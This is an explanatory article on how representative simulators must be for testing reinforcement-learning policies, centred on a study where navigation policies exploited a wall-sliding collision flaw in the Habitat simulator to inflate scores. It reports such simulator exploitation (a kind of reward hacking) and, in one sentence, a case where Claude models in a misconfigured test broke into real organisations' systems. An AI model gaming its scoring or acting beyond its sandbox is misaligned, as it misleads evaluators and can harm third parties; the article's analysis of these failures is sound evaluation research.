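# Testing reinforcement learning policies in simulation, and the problem of representative simulators

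## Why learned policies are tested in simulation, and what makes a simulator representative

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and a scoring rule returns a number called the reward. Over many attempts, the training algorithm makes the agent favour actions that bring more reward in the long run. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that picks the next action from what the agent has observed so far and is usually stored in the weights of a neural network. A policy can steer a delivery robot through a warehouse, hold a balloon over one spot on the map or balance the load on a power grid.

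A simulator is a program that replaces the real environment. It takes the policy's action and computes the next observation using equations of physics, recorded data or a second neural network (a world model). Engineers typically train policies for physical machines in simulators, because learning by trial and error involves more errors than a real machine can withstand. They also test the finished policy in a simulator before using it in the real world. Testing requires a more accurate simulator than training does, because training in a crude simulator can still produce a good policy, but a good test score from a crude simulator may be wrong.

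Developers of large language models now use reinforcement learning too. The model works through tasks in a practice environment, such as writing code, calling software tools or talking to a customer. A program or another model grades the outcome, and training strengthens whatever led to high grades. The policy is the language model, and its environment is made up of imitation files, websites and users. Testing the model there raises the same question as testing a robot in simulation, which is how closely the environment resembles the real one.

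### Reasons for simulated tests

The most obvious reason is safety. A policy that crashes a simulated vehicle breaks nothing and injures nobody. This holds only if the test is isolated from the real world. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026, describes cases where that isolation failed. A misconfigured test environment left several of Anthropic's Claude language models with internet access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

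Cost matters nearly as much. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey of the field, point out that current simulators run thousands of robots in parallel on graphics processors, faster than real time, while a real trial needs hardware and usually a person to reset the scene. The saving recurs, because a change to the software can make old test results obsolete. Simulation also makes experiments repeatable. An engineer can start two policies from exactly the same position, with the same lighting and the same random disturbances, and put the difference in their scores down to the policies. (Some simulators give different results on identical runs, which weakens this advantage without removing it.)

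Simulation also lets testers create conditions that seldom occur in the real world. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show with statistical confidence that a driving system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers. It would also expose other road users to the failures that the testers were looking for. A simulator can repeat a rare event, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, ten thousand times in an afternoon without endangering anyone.

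These advantages let developers test a policy's safety before running it on the real system, but a reinforcement-learning policy that meets its safety limit in simulation can still break it in use. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) says that the decision to deploy currently rests either on unquantified judgment or on real trials of the policy whose safety is in doubt. The safety guarantee of the paper's own method, Dejavu, does not depend on the simulator, and a worse simulator only increases the amount of data the method needs from the real system. Most developers, however, want the simulated result itself to count as evidence, so they need a simulator that resembles the place of use in the ways that matter.

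### The reality gap and the performance gap

The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one, while the performance gap is the difference between the same policy's results in those two environments. Aljalbout and colleagues give formulas for both.

Write T(· | s, a) for the probabilities of the next state of the world, given that the world is in state s and the agent takes action a, and O(· | s) for the probabilities of what the sensors then report. The reality gap has two main parts, a gap in dynamics and a gap in perception:

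G_dyn = E₍s,a₎ [ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

G_perc = Eₛ [ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

D is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and E is an average over the states and actions that arise in reality. For the performance gap, let J(π) be the expected return of policy π, meaning the sum of its rewards over a run, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Then

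G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

D does not depend on the policy, but the performance gap does, so one simulator has a separate performance gap for each policy. A policy that moves a robot arm slowly may score the same in simulation and on the real machine, while one that swings the arm at full speed may score far worse on the real machine, because slow motion is less sensitive to errors in modelling forces and delays. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that simulators cannot replicate the real dynamics exactly and do not need to, because a robust policy can transfer well across a considerable reality gap.

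Because the performance gap is an absolute value, it does not show whether the simulator is more benign or harsher than reality. A more benign simulator hides failures, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, while a harsher one produces false alarms that lead engineers to look for defects that do not exist. Only false confidence puts an unsafe policy on the road. The gap also compares averages, so it does not show whether the same runs fail in simulation and in reality. Suppose that a policy fails 10 runs out of 100 in each, but never the same ones. The performance gap is zero, yet 10 of the 90 runs that passed in simulation fail in reality. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents that operate smart homes, defines false clearance risk as the probability that a run fails in reality given that it passed in simulation, which is 11% in this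 example. Measuring it takes paired trials, in which the same policy starts from the same conditions in simulation and in reality.

The reality gap is made up of many smaller gaps. In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues sort these by where they arise and give a typical symptom of each. The table gives one example from each group, plus a separate row for people in the robot's surroundings, whom the survey covers under dynamics.

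| Source of the gap | What simulators commonly simplify | Effect on the real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | A battery's voltage drops under load and with age | Motors deliver less torque than they did in simulation |
| Sensing | Depth cameras err more at some distances and lose data at the edges of objects; many simulators add the same random noise everywhere | A policy that coped with uniform noise fails under the real pattern |
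| Actuation | Motors respond with a lag and gears have play; many simulators apply the commanded force at once | Movements come late or turn jerky, above all at speed |
| Other people | People respond to context, sometimes irrationally; simulated people follow set paths and simple reactions | The policy depends on reactions that real people do not show |
| System design | Communication links lose data, and a safety layer may then slow the robot to a stop | The robot freezes or makes fallback motions that never occurred in training |

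Some of these gaps are easier to find than others. Where engineers have recordings from the real machine, they can compute the offline replay error. They set the simulator to the state in which a real run began, feed in the actions that the real machine took, and compare the simulated states with the recorded ones:

E_replay = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ sₜ(sim) − sₜ(real) ‖²

T is the number of steps. The method needs no new real trial, which helps when the hardware is scarce or the policy may be dangerous. Aljalbout and colleagues regard a high error as a strong sign of a large reality gap. A low error is weaker evidence of a small gap than it seems, because it covers only the situations in the recording, and a new policy may encounter others. A high error can also mislead, because replay is "open-loop", meaning that the actions are fixed in advance and nothing corrects a small deviation. In an unstable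 system such as a hovering drone, the deviation grows step by step. A policy that uses the drone's position to correct its course might have behaved almost identically in simulation and in reality.

### Fidelity and predictivity

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches reality in its appearance and physics. Predictivity is how well results in the simulator forecast results in reality. A simulator can gain fidelity without gaining predictivity, so better graphics or more detailed physics do not always make its tests more trustworthy.

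Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, trained navigation policies for three different legged robots in two simulators and tested them in the real world. Policies trained with simple models of the robots' motion, built from real measurements, transferred better than those trained with detailed physics. The detailed physics slowed the simulation, so the policies got less practice, and they also became tuned to its inaccuracies. This result is about training, though, and a simulator that produces better policies might still predict their real scores badly. *PolaRiS* (2025) addresses testing more directly. It reports how well simulated scores of robot-arm policies agreed with real ones at several levels of visual quality. Agreement was best with Gaussian splatting, a technique that rebuilds a real scene from images of it, and worse with conventional ray-traced rendering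 or with textures removed. Giving the policies some additional training on simulated data also mattered a good deal, so realistic images alone don't show that a simulator will accurately predict the real scores of a policy that acts on camera images.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) concludes from earlier robotics work that developers should demonstrate a simulator's usefulness with paired measurements in simulation and the real world, instead of inferring it from realism. A common summary of such measurements is the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), the correlation across several policies between their simulated and real scores.

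Of the 235 studies on self-driving cars that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, 76% address ways to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Nearly all of them (94%) report some validation or measurement, but only 61 studies use more than one type of measure (sensor agreement, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, safety outcomes). Even using several types does not establish which discrepancies change a test's conclusion. For example, a study can show that its simulated road markings look more like real ones without showing whether the car now brakes in the same places in simulation as on the road.

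### Validating the policy and validating the simulator

Validating a policy means checking that it behaves properly. The simulator used for that check needs its own validation, to check that it is suitable. Neither validation can substitute for the other. A worked example from the University of York illustrates the difference.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) takes an existing method for building safety arguments about machine learning and adapts it to reinforcement learning. The adapted method requires a simulator that supplies training data to reproduce the real dynamics (accuracy), cover the operating environment adequately (completeness), and give the agent inputs that mirror those of the deployed system (relevance). A further property, balance, concerns how often training visits different kinds of situation.

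The paper's example is a wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In 1,000 simulated trials, it met all three requirements: it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, averaged about 16 time steps in unsafe zones and collided in 7.6% of missions. A separate verification team then ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and time in unsafe zones rose to more than 23 steps, both outside the required limits, so the paper recommends returning to an earlier stage of development.

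This is a sound way to validate the policy, and it found a weakness that random starting positions had hidden. The paper does not examine the simulator as closely. Its example assumes that the software models the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, and the paper leaves a physical robot to future work. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because the policy passed the first requirement by only 0.2 percentage points, and chance variation over 1,000 trials is about 1.5 points either way. A simulator that overstated the vehicle's performance by half a point would have been enough to turn a failure into a pass.

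What validating the simulator would involve is fairly well understood for conventional, hand-built ones. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) refers to established procedures for assessing whether a simulator's outputs are representative enough for the intended use. Engineers can quantify the remaining gap against real reference data, put a bound on it and report it. (The paper's own concern is with world models that generate situations for which no recording exists to compare.)

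Intended use matters because some simulators are not meant to represent the real system closely. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL* (Nan Jiang, 2025) distinguishes the "digital twin" from what it calls, for want of a better term, the "vibe simulator". A digital twin is a near replica of the real system, and engineers train the final policy in it before transferring that policy to the real system. A vibe simulator captures only the essential dynamics, and engineers use it to debug a procedure: how to collect data, which algorithm to run on them, and how to evaluate the result. They can discard the policy it produces because they will train the real one on data from the real system.

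Jiang reached the distinction after a misunderstanding with a collaborator about a wireless network project. The collaborator thought they needed to model how radio beams reflect, which might have been an insurmountable task. Jiang wanted a simple sandbox to check whether the planned procedure could work at all. Such a sandbox needs to match the real system's constraints more than its physics. If the real network will allow only passive logging, the test must use only passive logs, even though the simulator would permit millions of experiments. Success in the sandbox gives some reason to try the procedure on the real system, and failure can rule out options that could not have worked. Neither result measures how often a particular policy will drop calls. Confusion arises when someone uses a sandbox score to support a claim that requires a digital twin.

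### How close is close enough

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement-learning theory, goes back to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. It uses the error in a simulator's single-step predictions to bound the error in the simulator's estimate of a policy's total score.

Let the reward at every step lie between 0 and 1 and be the same function in both worlds. Let γ be the discount factor, a number a little below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The highest possible return is then 1/(1 − γ). Suppose that at every step the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most ε in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. The two expected returns of any policy then satisfy

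| J_sim(π) − J_real(π) | ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

When γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. An L1 distance of ε = 0.01 means that the simulator assigns half a percent of the probability to the wrong next state, which most engineers would call excellent. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5, so a policy that scores 90 in the simulator is only guaranteed a real score of at least 40.5. When ε is a little over 0.02, the bound reaches 100 and no longer rules out any possible real score.

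The squared term is responsible. A misstep can cost everything that would have followed it, up to 100 points, and there are in effect about 100 steps at which a misstep can happen; half a percent of 100 times 100 is 50. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found some slack in this reasoning, because it keeps adding new errors to runs that have already gone wrong. Their corrected bound, with identical rewards, is

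1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For the same numbers it gives 33.1 instead of 49.5. The bound cannot be improved under these assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct two environments that differ by exactly this amount. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every step in one environment, while in the other it has an ε/2 chance at each step of entering a state where it earns nothing for ever. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from the tightness of such bounds that progress has to come from how developers build the simulator, not from sharper analysis of the gap.

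The lemma is correct but seldom helps, because it has to cover the worst case, in which every error does as much damage as possible. It also suits physical machines badly, because their states are continuous. If a simulated robot always stops one millimetre from where the real one stops, the two outcomes never coincide, and the L1 distance between their distributions is 2, the maximum, even though the millimetre may not matter. And nobody can measure ε in every state a robot could enter. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a less pessimistic version, which replaces the worst-case error with the average error over the states and actions that the policy reaches in one of the two environments. This is closer to practice, since a warehouse robot's simulator need not get staircases right if the robot never goes near one. Approving a simulator for one policy therefore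 does not validate it for another, especially one that has learned to exploit the simulator's errors (simulator exploitation).

A simulator that is wrong on very few steps can still be badly wrong about how often a policy succeeds. For example, a robot might have to complete 100 steps, with a 1% chance on each step that a wheel catches on a cable and the run fails. If the simulator leaves out this cause of failure, every simulated run succeeds, but only 37% of real runs do (0.99 to the power of 100), even though the simulator is right on 99% of steps. An engineer who checked it against 100 recorded steps would have a 37% chance of missing the problem, and would need about 300 steps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For the omission to affect no more than 1% of runs, the chance of a catch would have to be about 0.01% per step.

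A simulator whose wheels turn 1% too fast is wrong at every step, but a policy that monitors its course will correct the small deviation, and its real score may hardly change. Per-step accuracy ranks this simulator far below the one without cables, even though the one without cables is more dangerous. In practice, a simulator must match reality very closely where an error would end a run or push it beyond recovery, but only roughly where the policy can notice and undo the error.

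### Four claims that a simulated test may support

Whether a simulator is representative also depends on what the tester wants to conclude. In one experiment by Zhan and colleagues, an agent switched off a smart light and checked the result a tenth of a second later. All five trials passed in simulation, but a camera showed the lamp still lit in each one. When the light had time to settle, it was off every time. The simulator was therefore representative for testing whether the light ends up off, but not whether it is off when the agent checks. All 240 of the study's light trials passed in simulation, but the camera recorded 42 of these sub-second failures.

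People usually test a policy to show that it can fail, that it is better than another policy, that it fails at a given rate, or that its serious failures are rarer than some bound.

One simulated run is enough to show that a failure is possible, provided the events in it could happen in reality. The simulator only has to be accurate for that run. The search near the obstacle in the York example is a test of this kind, and its results would justify further work on the vehicle even if the simulator's overall success rates were off by ten percentage points. A simulated failure may be a false alarm, but physically repeating the situation can often reveal this. A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence, because the simulator may not reproduce them or the searcher may not have chosen the situations that cause them.

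Ranking two policies in simulation requires the simulator's errors to affect both about equally. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes a learned simulator in which robot-arm policies scored slightly higher than on the real arm. Simulated and real scores still rose and fell together over four tasks with 20 starting positions each, so a policy with a clear lead in the simulator would probably lead in reality. Those policies had learned by imitating demonstrations. A policy trained inside the simulator might learn to exploit its flaws, which would inflate its score more than its rivals' scores. *A Practical Recipe* warns that ordinary correlation becomes unstable when the policies' real success rates are similar, and that it does not test whether the policies are ranked in the right order. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) does test the order,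 and it weights each wrongly ordered pair by the difference in their real performance.

A simulator with a constant bias can still rank policies correctly, but the failure rates it gives will be wrong. To state that a policy fails in 2% of runs, a tester needs simulated outcomes that are right on average and a mix of conditions that matches the mix in use. Suppose that a robot fails on 20% of runs over wet floors and 1% over dry ones, and that the simulator reproduces both figures. If half of the simulated floors are wet, the test gives a failure rate of 10.5%. If only 5% of the floors in the actual building are wet, the true rate is just under 2%, so the test overstates it by about five times. In their own work, Zhan and colleagues treat a measured risk as valid only for the exact conditions that produced it, and call for a new measurement if any of those conditions change.

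The most demanding claim is that serious failures are rarer than some small bound. To support it, a simulator must include every mechanism that contributes materially to such failures and produce each at about the right frequency, including in combinations its builders may never have seen. More runs do not make up for a missing mechanism. A million clean runs in a simulator without a battery model give no evidence about accidents that begin with a drop in voltage. Paired trials can settle a ranking with fairly little testing, but they are of little help here because a few hundred of them will almost certainly include no serious failure, either in simulation or in reality. The real data that could check the claim are scarce for the same reason engineers turned to simulation.

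## An indoor robot that learned to exploit its simulator

In 2019 the Habitat Challenge, a contest for navigation policies, ranked its entries entirely in simulation. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, asked whether such a contest would have the same winners on a real robot. They ran nine policies of their own in a real room and in a simulated copy of it. With the simulator on the contest's settings, the two sets of scores agreed poorly. They traced this mainly to a flaw in how the simulator handled collisions, which the policies had learned to exploit.

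In the contest's task, PointGoal navigation, a robot starts in a building it has never seen, receives the distance and direction of a goal, and has to get there using camera images and a reading of its own position and heading. It can move forward 25 cm, turn left or right, or stop. In the study, a run succeeded if the policy issued the stop command within 20 cm of the goal, and failed if the robot needed more than 200 actions or collided more than 40 times.

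A second score, success weighted by path length (SPL), also rewards directness:

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the robot took. A policy that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5.

### The paired trials

The real environment was a 6.5 by 10 metre room. Kadian and colleagues arranged tall cardboard boxes in it in three layouts, from easy to hard, and scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes. They then loaded the scans into Habitat, the simulator the contest used.

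They had trained the nine policies by reinforcement learning in scans of 72 other buildings, for 500 million steps each, so the room was new to all of them. Three policies used colour images, three used readings from a depth camera, and three used depth that a neural network had estimated from colour images. The policies also differed in the settings of the simulator used to train them. Each policy drove five routes three times in each of the three layouts, which made 405 runs on the robot. The same 405 runs were done in simulation, for 810 in all. The robot runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total, with a person watching throughout, while the simulated runs took less than a minute altogether.

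The robot and the simulator ran identical code, which removed one common source of spurious differences. The researchers gave the simulated robot the real one's dimensions and camera angle, but they also changed the real setup to match the simulator. The contest assumed that a robot always knows exactly where it is, which no indoor robot does, so they replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner. This cut the average position error from about 40 cm to about 7 cm. They used tall boxes as obstacles because the scanner and the camera are half a metre apart in height, and the scanner would detect little more of a chair or table than its thin legs. The comparison therefore holds for a room without ordinary furniture. Kadian and colleagues consider the room complex enough for estimating predictivity but not for measuring how well a policy navigates.

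To express the agreement in one number they proposed the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). If sᵢ is the simulated score of policy i, rᵢ is its real score, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the policies, then

SRCC = Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

The SRCC is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value near 1 means that a policy with a better simulated score can be expected to do better on the robot, and a value near 0 means that simulated scores don't help predict which policy will do better. A constant error doesn't affect the coefficient, so a simulator that overstates every policy's score by 20 points can still have an SRCC of 1.

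Under the contest's settings the SRCC was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Nearly every policy succeeded in almost all its simulated runs, while success on the robot varied widely. The nine policies form 36 pairs, and in nine of those pairs the policy with the higher SPL in simulation had the lower SPL on the robot.

### How sliding along walls raised the score

The flaw lay in how Habitat handled collisions. If the robot is already touching a box and the policy outputs a forward action, Habitat registers the collision but slides the robot along the surface of the box instead of stopping it. It then measures the distance travelled as a straight line from the old position to the new one. If a corner of the box lies between them, the line passes through the box, and the recorded path is shorter than any path a solid robot could take. For example, a robot that slides 15 cm along one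 face and 10 cm along the next has moved 25 cm, but Habitat records 18 cm.

This lets a policy steer roughly towards the goal and be deflected around obstacles, without learning to keep clear of them. It also shortens the recorded path length pᵢ, which raises SPL, the score the agent was optimising, according to Kadian and colleagues. Training reinforces behaviour that raises the score, so the policies learned to take shortcuts through places where no robot could go.

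The real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. If the policy repeats the same movement after a collision, the robot stays against the box. The researchers found that in runs with more than 40 collisions, the robot was typically stuck.

Sliding was a deliberate feature that makes a simulated body easy for a person to steer, and video games commonly use it for that reason. Several other research simulators had it switched on by default. It became a problem when the simulated body was steered by policies that had trained for hundreds of millions of steps and were scored on path length.

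This is simulator exploitation, and there are earlier examples of it. Kadian and colleagues mention simulated creatures that evolved to be very tall so that they could move by falling over instead of walking, and agents in a hide-and-seek game by the AI company OpenAI that learned to "surf" on top of obstacles. *Sim2Real Predictivity* also measures how such behaviour affects the value of a test.

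### Changing the simulator to suit the test

Kadian and colleagues then set out to optimise the simulator's settings. They tried 22 combinations, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of actuation noise, the random error between the movement a policy commands and the one the robot makes. For each combination, they recomputed the nine simulated scores and the SRCC. They needed no new runs on the robot, because its scores do not depend on the simulator's settings.

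The best combination was no sliding and no noise. The SRCC rose from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five. The SPL scores of all nine policies are below.

| Camera input | Noise in training | Sliding in training | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.5 | off | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
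| Depth | 1.0 | off | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | 0.5 | off | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Estimated depth | 1.0 | off | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Colour | 0.5 | off | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Colour | 1.0 | off | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Depth | 0 | on | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Estimated depth | 0 | on | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0 | on | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

With sliding on, the simulator overstated SPL by 0.10 on average. Without it, the simulator understated SPL by 0.05, so the remaining bias leaned towards false alarms, not false confidence. The surviving ranking errors were also milder. With sliding on, the simulator placed a policy that scored 0.53 on the robot below one that scored 0.33. Once sliding was off, no wrongly ordered pair differed by more than 0.09 in reality. (These differences come from the rounded scores in the table.)

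The SRCC also depended on the quality of the scan. When the researchers deleted 5% of the triangles that make up the simulated room's surfaces, the SRCC fell by 23%. The paper does not show how the missing surfaces affected each policy, but the size of the drop suggests that a high SRCC measured with one scan may not hold for a poorer one.

### How much nine policies can establish

The rise in correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 is large, but it is based on only nine policies. Fisher's transformation, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation, converts the coefficient r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.844 and n = 9, z is 1.235 ± 0.80, which converts back to a 95% interval for r of about 0.41 to 0.97. The same method gives −0.55 to 0.75 for the original 0.18. Both intervals are calculated here from the published coefficients;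 the paper does not report them. They overlap, but the evidence for a real improvement is stronger than the overlap suggests, because both coefficients come from the same nine policies and the same real runs. However, the method assumes that the policies are independent, which may not hold here because they came from applying three training recipes to three kinds of camera input.

A more serious weakness is that Kadian and colleagues chose the simulator's settings using the same policies and the same room on which they then reported the improvement. They did not hold back a tenth policy or a second room to test whether the correlation still held. They also compared sliding on and off in a large set of scanned homes and offices, and every policy again scored lower without sliding. No robot drove through those buildings, so the comparison confirms that sliding inflates scores but not that the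 scores without it are right.

The choice of zero noise is also odd, because real robots do not move exactly as ordered, and the noise model came from motion-capture measurements of the same type of robot. Adding the wrong noise to a test can be worse than adding none, and Kadian and colleagues conclude that the model may not reflect the conditions their robot met.

However, that noise seems to have done no harm in training. For each kind of camera input, the policy trained with full noise did better on the robot than the one trained with half as much (0.74 against 0.59, 0.66 against 0.53, and 0.44 against 0.33). A policy trained with large random errors may learn to correct many kinds of error, even if the simulated errors don't follow the real pattern. But a simulator used for testing has to get the pattern roughly right, because its results are meant to predict how the policy will do on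 the robot.

Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world, and a run in which the robot wedges itself against a wall fits that description. Yet the three policies that trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, against 0.55 for the six that trained without it, and the best colour-camera policy was one of the three. Sliding did reliably distort the test. The simulator with sliding overstated the scores of the three policies that had trained with it by 0.16 on average, and those of the other six by 0.08. It's impossible to say how much harm sliding did in training, because the three policies that trained with it trained without noise, while the other six all trained with noise.

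### Why optimisation inflates simulated scores

A policy can exploit flaws less obvious than sliding. Training compares many versions of a policy and keeps those that score best in the simulator. A version may score well because it is good or because the simulator's errors happen to raise its score, and the score alone does not show which.

Suppose that ten policies would each succeed in 60% of real runs, and that the simulator is right on average but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the ten simulated scores will average about 75%, and the best of a thousand will average about 92%, although the policy with the best score would still succeed in only 60% of real runs.

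Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. They consider a simulator whose physical parameters ξ, such as masses, friction and delays, are uncertain. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of a policy with weights θ when the parameters are ξ, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average over n sampled sets of parameters. The bias is

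b = E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ E[ J(θ, ξ) ] ≥ 0

The first term is the trained policy's score in training, averaged over possible samples. The second is the best score any policy could achieve over the whole range of parameters. The bias cannot be negative, because on any sample the trained policy scores at least as well as the policy that is best over the whole range. This holds even if the parameter errors average out to zero.

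Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a person in a vertical catapult who doesn't know whether they are on Mars or Venus and wants to set the spring to fly no higher than necessary. The person must choose the setting based on a few earlier launches. If Venus happens to be over-represented among them, the setting will suit Venus too well, and the average height over those launches will look better than the person should expect next time. A larger sample reduces this bias. Muratore and colleagues therefore train policies on many randomly varied simulators (domain randomization) and estimate the remaining overfitting to decide when to stop.

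Their proof assumes that the real system is one of the systems that randomization can draw. Sliding does not fit that assumption, because the simulated robot would slide along the wall however an engineer varied friction, mass and noise. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of domain randomization, recalls an early warning by the roboticist Rodney Brooks about overfitting to effects that occur only in simulation. Randomization reduces a policy's dependence on the quantities that someone thought to vary, but it does not reveal a rule that is wrong in every version of the simulator.

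The same reasoning applies to the tuning of Habitat. The SRCC of 0.844 was the highest among 22 settings, and each setting's SRCC was a noisy estimate based on nine real scores, so new policies would probably produce a somewhat lower SRCC.

It also explains why a policy's score in the simulator that trained it is weak evidence, since training has already searched that simulator for errors that raise the score. Testing the policy in a second simulator with different errors is an easy check. One of Truong and colleagues' policies, for a small four-legged robot, succeeded in 49.8% of runs with detailed physics in Habitat, where it had trained, but in only 22.3% of runs in another simulator, iGibson. Both simulators use the same physics engine, so differences in how two teams had built on it were enough to cut the policy's success rate by more than half.

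### Lower fidelity and better transfer

The main finding of Truong and colleagues was that policies trained with simple models of motion transferred better than those trained with detailed physics. Some of the reasons they give concern only training, so the finding doesn't necessarily count against realistic simulators in general.

In the simple, "kinematic" simulation, the policy outputs a speed and direction once a second, and the simulator places the robot where that movement would take it. The detailed, "dynamic" simulation converts the same command into forces at the leg joints and computes the physics 240 times a second. The kinematic simulation is so much faster that policies trained in it completed 500 million steps in less than half the time that 50 million took in the dynamic one. A test needs only a few hundred runs, so speed is not a reason to use the kinematic simulation for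 testing.

The other reason is overfitting to the simulator's physics, which does matter for testing. The researchers ran their policies on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, over five routes in an office lobby, and in simulation over the same routes. A kinematic policy from Habitat succeeded in 93% of simulated runs and all 15 real ones, and the robot took similar paths in both. A dynamic policy from Habitat succeeded in 60% of simulated runs and 40% of real ones, while a dynamic policy from iGibson succeeded in 20% of simulated runs and about 67% of real ones. The iGibson policy therefore did worse than the dynamic Habitat policy in simulation but better on the robot, and the two policies' simulated and real paths did not correlate. With 15 real runs each, the difference between them on the robot could be chance (six successes against ten), but the iGibson policy's jump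 from 20% to 67% is harder to attribute to chance.

The simulator also had to be simple in the right places. Spot's own controller turns a commanded speed into leg movements and keeps the robot upright. Its workings are secret, so the dynamic simulation had to use a different controller and could be wrong in detail about something the real robot handles well. The kinematic simulation left out the legs, but it kept the robot in place whenever a movement would end in a collision, so a policy could not benefit from hitting a wall as it could in the contest version of Habitat. In this respect, which was decisive for navigation, the cruder simulator was more faithful than the earlier one.

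Adding some realism also helped. Truong and colleagues measured the difference between commanded and actual speeds on a real Spot robot, using 6,000 samples, and trained more kinematic policies with noise of that size. These policies also succeeded in every real run and took more direct routes, with an SPL of about 0.88 instead of 0.83. The researchers limit their conclusion to tasks where a policy can issue high-level commands and leave their execution to a reliable controller. They consider an accurate physical simulation essential for walking itself or for handling objects with fingers.

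### Later measurements of navigation

Other researchers soon relied on the result from the cardboard-box room. When COVID-19 restrictions kept researchers away from their robots, Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021), in *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, used a second simulation in place of reality. They used a scan of a room of the same size with the same routes, turned sliding off, and cited the high predictivity that Kadian and colleagues had found. But they also added noise to the second simulation's cameras and movements to make it more like the real world, whereas Kadian and colleagues had found the high correlation in a simulator without movement noise. Truong and colleagues tried several noise models so as not to depend on any one of them, and their method outperformed the alternatives with each. This is reasonable evidence that the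 method copes with a change of simulator, though the SRCC of 2020 does not strictly cover the settings they used.

In a later study, simulation predicted real results much better when it matched the real place and task. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (Silwal and colleagues, 2023) compared neural networks that turn camera images into input for a policy, on tasks that included navigation and several for robot arms. Scores on a general simulated benchmark had an SRCC of −0.475 with real results, so the networks that did better in simulation tended to do worse on the robots. When the researchers built simulations that mirrored their real set-ups, the SRCC was 0.895.

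Making a virtual copy of a real room has since become much cheaper. Chhablani, Ye and colleagues, in *EmbodiedSplat* (2025), recorded rooms at a university with a handheld iPhone, which took 20 to 30 minutes per room. They turned the recordings into 3D models using both Gaussian splatting and Polycam, a commercial scanning app, and loaded the models into Habitat. The task was to find the spot where a given photograph was taken. In a lounge, a policy trained on scans of real homes succeeded in 50% of real runs, and in 70% after further training in either model of the lounge. A policy trained on artificial homes improved from 10% to 50% with the Polycam model and to 40% with the Gaussian splatting model. The reported SRCC was between 0.87 and 0.97.

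Each of those percentages comes from ten runs, so the rise from 50% to 70% is two more successes. The policies also ranged from very poor to fairly good, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlation also doesn't mean that the simulated success rates were accurate. After the further training, the first policy succeeded around 90% of the time in simulation but only 70% on the robot.

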